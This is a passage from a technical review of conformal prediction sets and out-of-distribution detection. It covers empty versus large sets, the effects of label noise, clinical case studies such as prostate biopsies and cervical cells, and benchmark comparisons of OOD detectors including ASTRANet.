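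BCOPS estimates a ratio and then finds a threshold for it. Wang and Qiao object that even a good estimate of the ratio may not give the smallest prediction sets, because the classifier is not trained to make them small. Their method, Generalized Prediction Sets (GPS), uses the same model of the batch as BCOPS but learns the boundary of each class directly.

For class k, GPS looks for a region that contains as few batch inputs as possible while leaving out at most a chosen share of the labelled examples of class k. An input gets the label of every region it falls in, and an input outside all the regions gets an empty set. Counting inputs on each side of a boundary makes the optimisation hard, so Wang and Qiao replace the counts with a smoother penalty that grows with an input's distance beyond the boundary. They also add a term that favours small regions, which is meant to improve detection.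 Another version weights each feature and removes the features that don't help.

The optimisation for each class is independent, so many computers can share the work when there are many classes. The published version, *Set-valued Classification with Out-of-distribution Detection for Many Classes* (Wang and Qiao, 2023), reports a good balance between accuracy, set size and detection. Wang and Qiao have since extended the approach to neural networks in *Deep Generalized Prediction Set Classifier and Its Theoretical Guarantees*. They prove that the average set size approaches the best that the chosen type of network can achieve, and report better results than the methods they compared on several benchmarks. *Generalized Prediction Set with Bandit Feedback* (Wang and Qiao, 2025) extends the approach to systems that receive partial feedback on their predictions instead of the true labels.

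### Mislabelled training data

All these methods rely on correct labels in the training data. In *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, de Farias and de Castro (2025) tested BCOPS with some labels replaced at random. They used the ten-feature simulation, a second simulation with ten classes, and MNIST with the digits 6 to 9 as outliers, all at 95% coverage.

In the first simulation, coverage stayed stable up to about 40% noise, and in the other two experiments average coverage almost never fell below 95%. But in all three, the share of outliers with empty sets dropped sharply within the first 10% of noise, so a user who monitored only coverage would have missed the problem. De Farias and de Castro suggest that coverage may have stayed high because BCOPS was including most of the labels in its sets.

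Mislabelled calibration examples are a likely explanation. Suppose a class has 100 calibration examples, and eight of them really belong to other classes. These eight will usually have the lowest scores. At α = 5%, the threshold is about the fifth-lowest score, so it falls among the mislabelled examples. An outlier then only has to resemble the class about as well as the mislabelled examples do, so many more outliers get a label.

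Detection partly recovered at higher noise levels. De Farias and de Castro attribute the recovery in the two-class simulation to symmetry, since the labels of the two classes swap as noise increases. With more classes, heavy noise turns each labelled class into a mixture of all the known ones. Outliers may still differ from that mixture, so BCOPS can reject them even though it can no longer tell the known classes apart.

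### What the batch must contain

BCOPS needs enough outliers in the batch to learn from. They made up a third of the batch in the simulation and 40% in Han and colleagues' test on digits. In the network data they were only 3.5%, but that was still thousands of examples. A hospital that classifies 50 scans a day might see one stroke patient among them. Including that scan in the batch would not make it easier to reject, because BCOPS would score it with a classifier trained on the other half of the batch, which contains no stroke scans.

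Small batches can still help if outliers are common. Han and colleagues tried CSForest with 200 labelled images of each digit from 0 to 5 and a batch of five images of each digit from 0 to 9, so 20 of the 50 images in the batch were outliers. CSForest gave empty sets to about 40% of the outliers. Density-based sets did far worse, with a wrong label in about 95% of sets on average. But CSForest's sets also contained a wrong label for about 42% of the images of digits 0 to 5.

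For small batches, Guan and Tibshirani suggest a weighting that mixes the batch density with the training density and gives smaller batches less influence. For a single new input, they propose using the training density where it is above some constant c, and c everywhere else. The resulting prediction set would behave like a probability-based set where training data are common and like a density-based set where they are rare. Guan and Tibshirani leave the idea for future work.

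A good detection rate on one batch also doesn't guarantee a good rate on the next. If next month's outliers come from another disease, the old classifiers may label them, like the input at −20 in the two-class example. Retraining on each new batch can correct this, but an input's prediction set then depends on the other inputs in its batch. The same stroke scan could get an empty set in a batch with many stroke patients and the label "healthy" in another.

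Changes within the known classes are a deeper problem. If a hospital replaces its scanner, a classifier can separate all the new scans from the old labelled ones by image contrast alone. Every new scan might then get an empty set, including those of healthy patients. The empty sets would correctly signal that the scanner had changed, but they would break the coverage guarantee and be useless for diagnosis.

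*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if the joint distribution of inputs and labels can change without restriction, even unlimited unlabelled test inputs cannot determine thresholds that give small sets with the required coverage in every class. The unlabelled inputs show which inputs have become common, but not how each class's scores have changed. A method can still guarantee coverage by returning every label, but then no set is ever empty. Useful sets require either an assumption, such as unchanged class densities, or some labelled examples from the new conditions.

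## When a set with several labels signals unfamiliarity

Many users take a set with several labels to mean that the input is ambiguous, and an empty set to mean that it is unfamiliar. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues justify this reading for two classes, where a set contains both labels if confidence in each is too high to rule either out, and is empty if confidence in both is too low. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, instead expect a well-calibrated method to return larger sets for OOD inputs because it is more uncertain about them. An OOD input can produce either an empty set or a larger one, depending on the score, the error level and the network.

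### One image, several possible sets

Suppose a classifier with ten classes receives an image of a novel class and gives every label a probability of 0.10. LAC keeps the labels whose probability is above a fixed threshold, so it returns no labels if the threshold is 0.45 and all ten if it is 0.05. APS without randomisation adds labels until their total probability reaches a threshold, so it returns nine labels if that threshold is 0.90. A density-based set depends on where the image's features lie. The table compares this case with one where the network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.99.

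| Method | Every label at 0.10 | One label at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| LAC, bar at 0.45 | empty | one label |
| LAC, bar at 0.05 | ten labels | one label |
| APS, threshold at 0.90 | nine labels | one label |
| Density-based, features far from every class | empty | empty |
| Density-based, features close to one class | one label | one label |

The sets with a single wrong label are the most dangerous outcome because they look like ordinary predictions. The sets with nine or ten labels give a warning, but an image that really resembled all ten classes would get the same sets.

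The error level alone can decide between no labels and all ten, because a lower α lowers the LAC bar.

Whether a set has several labels or none also depends on the network. *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025) compares networks that sort particle-physics data into two classes. In a region where two of them could no longer separate the classes well, one often returned both labels and the other more often returned none. With LAC, this happens if one network's bar is below 1/2 and the other's is above it. The more accurate network usually has the higher bar, so its empty sets may only reflect how well it performs on other inputs.

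Some researchers treat empty sets and sets with several labels as interchangeable. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer patients, replaces every empty set with a set of both labels. This loses little information with the study's LAC-type score, because the patients with empty sets have probabilities near 50% and would get both labels at a lower α. With a density-based score, the same replacement would make an input far from the training data look like an ambiguous one.

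A score can also be designed to give unfamiliar inputs larger sets. *Beyond Heuristics* predicts molecular properties using a score that includes an estimate of the expected error based on molecular structure. Molecules unlike the training data tended to get larger sets. A common way to use such an estimate is to divide each label's score by it. An unfamiliar molecule has a large expected error, so all its labels get lower scores and more of them enter the set. A density-based score instead rises for every label when the input is unfamiliar, so fewer labels enter the set.

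### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous or noisy data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) argues that set size is likely to reflect mainly aleatoric uncertainty, because a softmax output gives a probability for each label but doesn't indicate how well the training data support that probability.

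Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a simulation in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*. They placed an input midway between clusters of examples from different classes and then moved the clusters towards it. Epistemic uncertainty fell because the input had more data nearby, and aleatoric uncertainty rose because the classes overlapped more. The class probabilities stayed equal throughout, so at a fixed threshold, a set built from them would not have changed.

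Their alternative is to measure how easily training can change the prediction, which they call formability. It is the rise in a label's probability when the input is added to the training data with that label. Suppose many versions of a network fit the existing data equally well. They might all give a label a probability of 0.5, or half might give it 0.9 and half 0.1. The average is 0.5 either way, so a set based on the average would be the same.

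In the first case, adding the input with that label to the data leaves the average at 0.5, because every version predicted the label equally well. In the second, the versions that gave the label 0.9 become nine times as plausible as those that gave it 0.1, and the average rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The formability is the increase, 0.32. Zargarbashi and colleagues prove that formability times the original average equals the variance between versions, here 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16. This variance is a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty.

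Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, retrains the model with each trial label. Where training data are sparse, retraining with almost any label can raise that label's probability above the threshold, which adds wrong labels to the set. Split conformal prediction doesn't retrain the model, so it lacks this effect. The difference in size between the two methods' sets therefore gives some information about unfamiliarity, but full conformal prediction also trains on more data, which tends to shrink its sets. In many of their tests, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that formability itself measured epistemic uncertainty about as well as the leading methods.

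### Set size as a detector

A detector has to rank inputs from least to most suspicious, and set size ranks them only coarsely. With K classes, set size can take at most K + 1 values, which leaves many inputs tied. With two classes, for example, a slightly odd input and a very odd one can both get the maximum of two labels.

Chau and colleagues measured the effect with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The OOD images came from CIFAR-100 (similar photographs of other classes), SVHN (house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The team treated images with larger prediction sets as more likely to be OOD and compared this method with a detector based on the largest softmax probability. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

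| Ranking by | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAC set size, α = 1% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LAC set size, α = 5% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| LAC set size, α = 10% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| APS set size, α = 1% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| APS set size, α = 5% | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| APS set size, α = 10% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

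At α = 1%, OOD images tended to get more labels than familiar ones, and set size detected them about as well as the largest probability did. At α = 10%, every LAC set had one label or none, and OOD images got empty sets more often than familiar ones. Ranking by size places empty sets as the least likely to be OOD, so AUROC fell far below chance. Reversing the ranking would give AUROCs of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.83. The signal therefore reversed between two common error levels, with the same network and images. At α = 5%, set size gave almost no signal, probably because nearly every set contained one label.

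APS kept the same direction at all three error levels, but it also became less accurate as α rose. One remedy is to use all the error levels together. Fuzziness, the sum of all p-values except the largest, equals the number of labels in the set beyond the first, averaged over α from 0 to 1. With LAC scores, fuzziness reached 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on the three collections, slightly better than the largest probability on each.

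No ranking did well on CIFAR-10.1, which contains newly collected photographs of the same ten classes. Ranking by LAC set size at α = 1% scored 0.57, and ranking by the largest probability scored 0.60.

### Prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, write that an empty set typically means the example was very different from the training data. Their main results contain no empty sets, even for tissue chosen because it was unusual.

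Researchers trained a system on 6,951 digitised biopsies from a Swedish screening trial to tell benign tissue from cancer. They used another 837 biopsies for class-conditional calibration, with a score based on the predicted class probabilities and α at 0.1%. They tested the system on 794 ordinary slides from the same laboratory and scanners, and on 179 slides of rare tissue that it had little or no training on. The rare tissue included benign conditions that mimic cancer and uncommon types of cancer.

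| Outcome | Ordinary slides | Atypical slides |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0 | 0 |
| Both labels | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |
| Correct single label | 618 (78%) | 33 (18%) |
| Wrong single label | 1 (0.1%) | 3 (2%) |
| Errors without prediction sets | 14 (2%) | 44 (25%) |

All 143 atypical slides that the system flagged for a pathologist had both labels. Two-class sets built from probabilities are never empty at an error level where some inputs get both labels. Since 175 ordinary slides got both, no image could have had an empty set, even one that wasn't a slide.

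Empty sets did appear in a second task, which graded the 354 ordinary slides with cancer on a five-step scale. Ten slides (3%) got no grade at 67% coverage, and seven got none at 80%. These slides came from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data, so their empty sets were not a sign of unfamiliar tissue.

The two-label sets were useful because they flagged 41 of the system's 44 errors, leaving only 3. But they also required a lot of pathologists' time, as they flagged 102 slides that the system would have diagnosed correctly. Flags were also common on ordinary slides. If 5% of a laboratory's slides were atypical, these rates would produce about 40 flags for atypical slides and 209 for ordinary ones in every 1,000 slides, so only about one flag in six would point to atypical tissue.

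It is also unclear whether the system reacted to unfamiliarity or to ambiguity. It flagged 106 of the 108 benign mimics but only 37 of the 71 rare cancers. The mimics look like cancer and are often difficult for pathologists too, so giving them both labels may have been reasonable.

There were too few calibration slides to support the target of 99.9% coverage. Class-conditional calibration at α = 0.1% needs 999 examples per class, and there were 471 benign slides and 366 with cancer. Under the p-value formula given earlier, every set would have contained both labels. But Olsson and colleagues describe the p-value as a simple proportion of calibration examples, apparently without the added 1. The set then excludes a label if the slide fits it worse than every calibration example of that class. For familiar slides, this guarantees a miss rate of at most about 0.2% for benign tissue and 0.3%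 for cancer, instead of the intended 0.1%.

Groups of slides gave a clearer signal of unfamiliar conditions than single sets. Olsson and colleagues used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, to compare the predictions for new slides with those for the calibration slides. They estimated how many slides the test needed to detect each change:

| Change from the training data | Slides needed |
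|---|---|
| Another scanner | 49 |
| Another scanner and laboratory (Karolinska University Hospital) | 10 |
| Another scanner and laboratory (Stavanger University Hospital) | 12 |

The scanner test used images of the same 449 slides from two scanners. It found no significant difference when the training and test images came from the same scanner, so the change of scanner probably caused the difference found when they came from different ones. A hospital could use such a test to discover within days that a system needs recalibration. But the test compares whole groups of slides, so it doesn't identify which slides are unfamiliar.

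### Cervical cells

An input's ambiguity is hard to measure from a single label. Hagos and colleagues avoided this problem by asking four experts to label each of their 438 test images of cervical cells. The images came from smears taken at a hospital in rural Kenya. The four classes were normal cells, low-grade changes, high-grade changes and artefacts. The experts often disagreed, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

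Hagos and colleagues could therefore check whether a set contained as many distinct labels as the experts had used in total, and whether the labels were the same. The table gives the range of results across their three networks at α = 5%.

| Method | Coverage of the majority label | Average set size | Same number of labels as the experts | Same labels as the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 89–93% | 1.60–1.85 | 75–85% | 32–34% |
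| APS | 94–96% | 2.08–2.27 | 76–93% | 26–29% |
| RAPS | 97–98% | 2.21–2.47 | 58–80% | 18–27% |

Set size reflected the experts' disagreement fairly well, and best with APS on a ResNet-18 network, at 93%. The sets' contents were much less accurate, and only 29% of the APS sets for that network had exactly the experts' labels. A set of two labels could therefore be a good sign that experts would disagree, even though it often didn't show which labels they would disagree about.

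In the OOD test mentioned earlier, Hagos and colleagues expected the sets to grow as they added noise to the cervical images. They also expected larger sets for the bone marrow cells, since none of the four diagnoses could be right for them.

| Network | More noise | Bone marrow |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | sets grew | no similar growth |
| ResNet-18 | no similar growth | no similar growth |
| EfficientNet-B0 | no similar growth | sets grew |

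The pattern held for LAC, APS and RAPS, so Hagos and colleagues attribute it to the features each network learned. They conclude that the prediction sets were better at showing ambiguity than at detecting OOD images. No network reacted to both noisy images and images of the wrong tissue, so a hospital that had tested its system on noisy images could not have predicted how it would handle the wrong tissue.

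Hagos and colleagues report the OOD results as trends in average set size, without detection or false-alarm rates. Some LAC sets may become empty while others grow, and these changes can cancel out in the average. The evidence against set size as an OOD signal would be stronger if they had counted both the sets that became empty and the sets that grew.

### How people use large sets

A large set might still help a person who has to label an unfamiliar image. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a preregistered online experiment with 600 participants, who each labelled 16 photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Twelve of the 16 were OOD because of heavy blur, snow or frost effects, but they still showed known classes. Participants saw either no predictions, the network's most probable label, its ten most probable labels, or a RAPS set at 95% coverage. They could always search the full list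 of classes and choose a label the network had not suggested.

The effects raised the median set size for images that were hard for the network from 15 labels to between 41 and 63, depending on the effect, but it stayed at one or two for easy images. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label for hard OOD images, which Zhang and colleagues divided by set size.

| Help given | Smaller sets (30 labels on average) | Larger sets (91 on average) |
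|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 52% |
| Most probable label | 17% | 41% |
| Ten most probable labels | 36% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 45% | 51% |

Participants were almost twice as accurate as those without help when the sets were smaller, but no more accurate when the sets were larger, where the shorter lists made people less accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding predictions when a hard OOD image has a very large set. But each column is based on only ten images, and some of the difference may come from how recognisable those images were.

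On easy OOD images, prediction sets made participants less accurate. Those who saw only the most probable label were right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw a prediction set, although both displays always included the correct answer.

People often miss the correct label even when the set contains it. The sets for the hard OOD images included the correct label 90% of the time, but participants chose it only about half the time. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set does not indicate which of its labels are more credible. In this experiment, the labels appeared in order of probability, but only the participants with shorter lists saw the probabilities.

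If the input belonged to a novel class, the search would be pointless because no label on the list could be right. Zhang and colleagues did not test that case or how people respond to an empty set.

Their images also show that a person who sees a set of 30 labels can't tell from its size alone whether the image is unfamiliar or whether to trust the first label. One group of ten easy OOD images averaged 28 labels per set, and the network's first choice was correct for all ten. A group of ten hard OOD images averaged 30 labels, and the first choice was wrong for all ten. Familiar images could have even larger sets, averaging about 52 labels in one hard group.

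## Comparison with detectors that score each input

Most OOD detectors compute one number for each input and flag the input if that number crosses a threshold. The empty-set rule works the same way, with credibility (the largest p-value over all labels) as the number and α as the threshold, because a prediction set is empty exactly when its credibility is at or below α. The rule can therefore be compared directly with other detectors.

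### Credibility as a detector score

When all classes share one threshold, a label's p-value falls as its score rises. The largest p-value then belongs to the label with the lowest score, s_min(x), and

credibility(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s_min(x)) / (n + 1).

Calibration turns s_min into a rank. This can create ties between inputs, because credibility takes at most n + 1 values, but it never reverses their order. With 19 calibration examples, every input that fits all the labels worse than the worst calibration example has a credibility of 1/20, whether it is slightly odd or pure noise. Apart from such ties, credibility has the same AUROC as s_min, so if s_min separates familiar from OOD inputs poorly, credibility does too, at every α. Calibration limits the false-alarm rate, but the number of OOD inputs the detector catches at that rate depends on the score.

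Class-conditional calibration can change the order, because it compares each label's score with the calibration examples of that class alone. Suppose the score is the distance from a class's centre. Healthy brain scans look alike, and 95% of them lie within 2 units of their centre. MS scans vary more, and 95% lie within 10 units of theirs. Two new scans arrive:

| | Distance to healthy centre | Distance to MS centre | Smallest distance | Set with separate thresholds, α = 5% |
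|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 4 | 20 | 4 | empty |
| Scan B | 12 | 6 | 6 | MS |

Scan B is more suspicious than scan A when they are ranked by smallest distance, which is 6 units for B and 4 for A. Using separate thresholds for healthy and MS scans reverses the ranking, because 4 units is far for a healthy scan but 6 units is ordinary for an MS scan.

Rescaling of this kind helps if the classes differ in spread and each has enough calibration examples to measure it. It can't fix a score that doesn't respond to unfamiliarity. In the earlier two-class example, LAC gives the remote input x = 20 a better score for the right-hand class than any realistic calibration example has, so that class stays in the prediction set even when the input is compared only with examples of that class.

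Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, describe OOD detection and conformal prediction as complementary, because OOD researchers design scores and conformal prediction provides a way to interpret them. They also built prediction sets from several OOD scores. Mahalanobis distance did better than the usual softmax-based score, and nearest-neighbour distance was another good candidate.

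A fair comparison requires equal false-alarm rates, but the empty-set rule at α = 5% can have any rate from zero to 5%. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the scores rank the inputs.

### What the main detectors measure

In the table below, z_k is the logit of class k, p_k is its softmax probability, and φ is the feature vector the network computes for the input, usually just before its last layer. μ_c is the centre of class c, and Σ describes how the features vary within classes. A higher score is stronger evidence that the input is out of distribution.

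| Detector | Score | Use of labels | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | −max p_k | only to train the classifier | almost none |
| Energy | −log(Σ_k exp z_k) | only to train the classifier | almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | smallest (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c) over all classes c | also to compute centres and spread | one pass through the training data, then a distance per class |
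| Nearest-neighbour distance | distance from φ to its k-th nearest training example | only to train the classifier | storing and searching the training features |
| Outlier exposure | any of the above, after extra training | also to mark which examples are outliers | collecting outliers and retraining |

Maximum softmax probability has been the standard baseline since 2016. LAC with a shared threshold ranks inputs in exactly the same order, so every benchmark result for this detector also applies to the credibility of LAC sets.

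Energy reflects the overall level of the logits, which the softmax function discards. The earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.41, while −8, −9 and −10 have an energy of 7.59, although both give the same probabilities. Energy therefore flags inputs with weak evidence for every class. Like the evidence-based score of Hoblos and colleagues, it fails when a network gives an unfamiliar input one high logit. It also cannot choose between labels, because it has the same value for every label. If it were used as a conformal score with a shared threshold, each set would contain either all the labels or none.

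The Mahalanobis distance scales each feature's deviation by how much that feature usually varies within classes. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 if it is 10.

Estimates of how much time the Mahalanobis distance takes to compute differ widely. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, timed a version called RMDS++, which rescales the features and subtracts the distance to the centre of the whole training set. With a ResNet-50 network, it took 65 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.6 for a detector that uses only the logits. Both times include running the network. But Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, found that the Mahalanobis distance in their detector, PRISM, added less than 1% to the running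 time for batches of at least 16 images. They first reduce the features to 512 dimensions and do the rest with a few matrix multiplications, so a slow implementation probably explains much of the 65 milliseconds.

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but it requires storing the training features. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, so storing 2,048 features for each takes about 2.5 billion numbers, or 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The Mahalanobis distance needs about six million numbers for the class centres and their shared spread. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) adds that users of nearest-neighbour distance have to maintain a searchable index as the reference data change.

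### Training with example outliers

Outlier exposure changes the network instead of the score. A common form adds a penalty to the training objective:

loss = classification loss on familiar examples + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k on example outliers.

The penalty is smallest when the network gives an outlier a probability of 1/K for every class. With three classes, the smallest possible penalty is 1.10, and it rises to 3.08 if the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The weight λ sets how much the penalty matters relative to accuracy on the familiar classes. The outliers need no class labels, but someone has to know that they are outliers. After training, even the maximum softmax probability may detect inputs similar to these outliers well. LAC sets would also detect them better, because lower probabilities make empty sets more likely.

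The main risk is that future outliers will differ from the examples. Krumpl and colleagues examined a simpler method with the same weakness. It leaves the network unchanged, computes a Mahalanobis distance at several layers, and uses example outliers to learn a weight for each layer. The best weights depended heavily on the examples. Some medical outliers led to more weight on the early layers, which respond to simple patterns, while ImageNet outliers led to more weight on later ones. Even two sets of near-OOD images for the same ImageNet network produced different weights.

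Training with example outliers does not guarantee a better detector. *RankOOD* (2025) compares 34 detectors and reports that its own method, based on how a network ranks the classes, outperformed all the outlier-exposure methods on far-OOD images for two of its three datasets.

### Near and far inputs in recent benchmarks

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, separates near-OOD from far-OOD test sets by their similarity to the in-distribution data (Genç and colleagues, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, 2026). For ImageNet, however, the benchmark's designers grouped the test sets by how hard they were to detect, according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Detectors do worse on near-OOD images for ImageNet partly because the harder test sets were put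 in that group.

Yahiaoui and colleagues compared their detector, BBAS, with results from the OpenOOD leaderboard and earlier papers. BBAS records the range of many internal measurements within clusters of training images, then scores how far a new image falls outside those ranges. The table gives AUROC for near-OOD images, then for far-OOD images. The networks are ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR collections and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The BBAS row shows one version of the method.

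| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.76, 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.81, 0.80 | 0.76, 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.59, 0.69 | 0.55, 0.74 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.91, 0.93 | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.71, 0.90 |
| BBAS | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.88 | 0.78, 0.95 |

The newer method's advantage is mostly on far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, the softmax baseline is within 0.03 of it on all three datasets, so the credibility of LAC sets would be nearly as good there. Far-OOD images aren't always easier to detect, since on CIFAR-100 the softmax baseline did slightly worse on them than on near-OOD images.

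Changing the network can reverse the ranking of the detectors. On far-OOD images for ImageNet, replacing ResNet-50 with the vision transformer ViT-B/16 lowered the AUROC of the energy score from 0.89 to 0.79 and raised that of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.74 to 0.93. The AUROC of ASH, which removes many of the network's internal activations before computing a score, fell from 0.96 to 0.52.

Pasarkar and Dieng therefore averaged their ImageNet results over three networks. Their detector, the Vendi Novelty Score, measures how much an input would increase the diversity of each class's training features, and gives more weight to the classes that the network considers probable. The first two test sets in this table are near-OOD and the other three are far-OOD:

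| Detector | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| RMDS++ | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The Vendi score performed best on average and took only 0.8 milliseconds per image on a ResNet-50. It worked about as well when Pasarkar and Dieng computed it from 1% of the training data. But SSB-Hard, whose classes are close in meaning to ImageNet's, remained difficult. The Vendi score's FPR95 was 76% there and 13% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

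Detectors built on large pretrained models still do worse on inputs that resemble the familiar data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, which compares images with text, and includes texts that describe things outside the known classes. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.97 for Textures and 0.84 for NINCO. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it separated handwritten digits almost perfectly but reached only 0.84 on CIFAR-10, whose photographs show similar subjects.

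### Beyond everyday photographs

Krumpl and colleagues tested 23 detectors on photographs, medical images and industrial images of items such as almonds and wheat. PRISM, their own detector, joins features from early and late layers into one list and finds the main directions in which familiar inputs vary. It multiplies the Mahalanobis distance along those directions by the squared length of whatever they leave unexplained. It needs no example outliers, and its settings stayed the same throughout. The table gives average AUROC:

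| Detector | Photographs | Medical | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Energy | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Mahalanobis distance, layers weighted using outliers | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| PRISM | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The softmax baseline did poorly on medical images, which matters for anyone who uses LAC sets in a hospital. On one task, which used frames from endoscopic video, its AUROC was 0.40. This is worse than a random ranking, because OOD frames tended to get more confident predictions than familiar ones. Credibility from LAC sets would have ranked the frames the same way. Detectors that measure distance in the features did better. The version that learned from outliers was the best of all on medical images, but its AUROC on ImageNet was only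 0.54.

These results conflict with those of Yahiaoui and colleagues. For ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Krumpl and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.42 for energy and 0.90 for the Mahalanobis distance. Yahiaoui and colleagues list 0.76 and 0.89 for energy on near-OOD and far-OOD images, and 0.55 and 0.74 for the Mahalanobis distance. Krumpl and colleagues also include a third category, extreme OOD, in their averages, but this cannot explain the gap. If the three categories had equal weights, energy would still average 0.55 with an AUROC of zero on the extreme images, and the Mahalanobis distance would average no higher than 0.77 with a perfect score on them. The two comparisons may have used ResNet-50s trained differently, which would affect both the logits and the features. Whatever the cause, a detector's position on a leaderboard is a weak guide to its performance on a user's own network.

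### ASTRANet's prediction sets

Few studies test empty sets and a dedicated detector on the same unfamiliar inputs. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (Sasli, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does so for astronomical transients, which are events, such as exploding stars, that brighten and fade. Astronomers identify transients from their spectra, which show how much light arrives at each wavelength. ASTRANet averages six trained networks to sort spectra into seven classes: four kinds of supernova, active galactic nuclei (galaxy centres powered by black holes), tidal disruption events (stars torn apart by black holes) and cataclysmic variables (white dwarfs that pull matter from a companion star). It classified 86.6% of 3,396 familiar test spectra correctly.

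The team left 289 spectra from 11 other classes out of the classifier's original training. None of the classifier's labels was right for these spectra, but some were close, because 115 of the spectra were rare relatives of a known class. These included 75 from novae, which are eruptions of cataclysmic variables, and 28 from quasars, a type of active galactic nucleus.

Sasli and colleagues call their prediction sets "adaptive prediction sets", the usual name for APS, but the rule keeps every label whose probability passes a fixed threshold, so these are LAC sets. Their results depended strongly on α:

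| α | Excluded classes | Familiar classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.82 labels on average | 1.37 labels on average |
| 0.10 | 77.5% with one label | 89% with one label |
| 0.20 | 40% empty | share of empty sets not reported |

At α = 0.10, more than three quarters of the excluded spectra got a single wrong label, which looked like an ordinary prediction. At α = 0.20, two fifths got an empty set. Sasli and colleagues interpret an empty set as a strong sign that a spectrum belongs to no known class.

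The error budget gives a rough estimate of the missing false-alarm rate, which is the share of familiar spectra with empty sets. The classifier's first choice was wrong for 13.4% of familiar spectra, but at α = 0.20 the sets must miss the true label for about 20%. The false-alarm rate is therefore at least the difference, about 7%, and at most about 20%. An empty set was between two and six times as common for an excluded spectrum as for a familiar one, so it is useful but not strong evidence of a new class.

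### ASTRANet's anomaly detector

The separate detector uses 16 scores, including maximum softmax probability, energy, several Mahalanobis distances and nearest-neighbour distance. A model made of many small decision trees combines them into one anomaly score. Before computing the scores, Sasli and colleagues fine-tuned the networks with outlier exposure. One penalty pushed example outliers towards equal class probabilities, and another pushed their features away from every class centre.

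They compared these steps at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| Detector | Excluded spectra caught |
|---|---|
| Four scores from the classifier's output | 7.6% |
| Two scores that mix several kinds of evidence | 9.0% |
| Four density scores | 27.7% |
| Six distance scores | 29.8% |
| All 16 scores, combined by decision trees | 34.3% |
| All 16 scores, after outlier exposure | 82.4% |

The first row helps explain the results of the LAC sets, which use the same class probabilities. On its own, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.88 for the best distance score. Conformal calibration could not have removed that difference.

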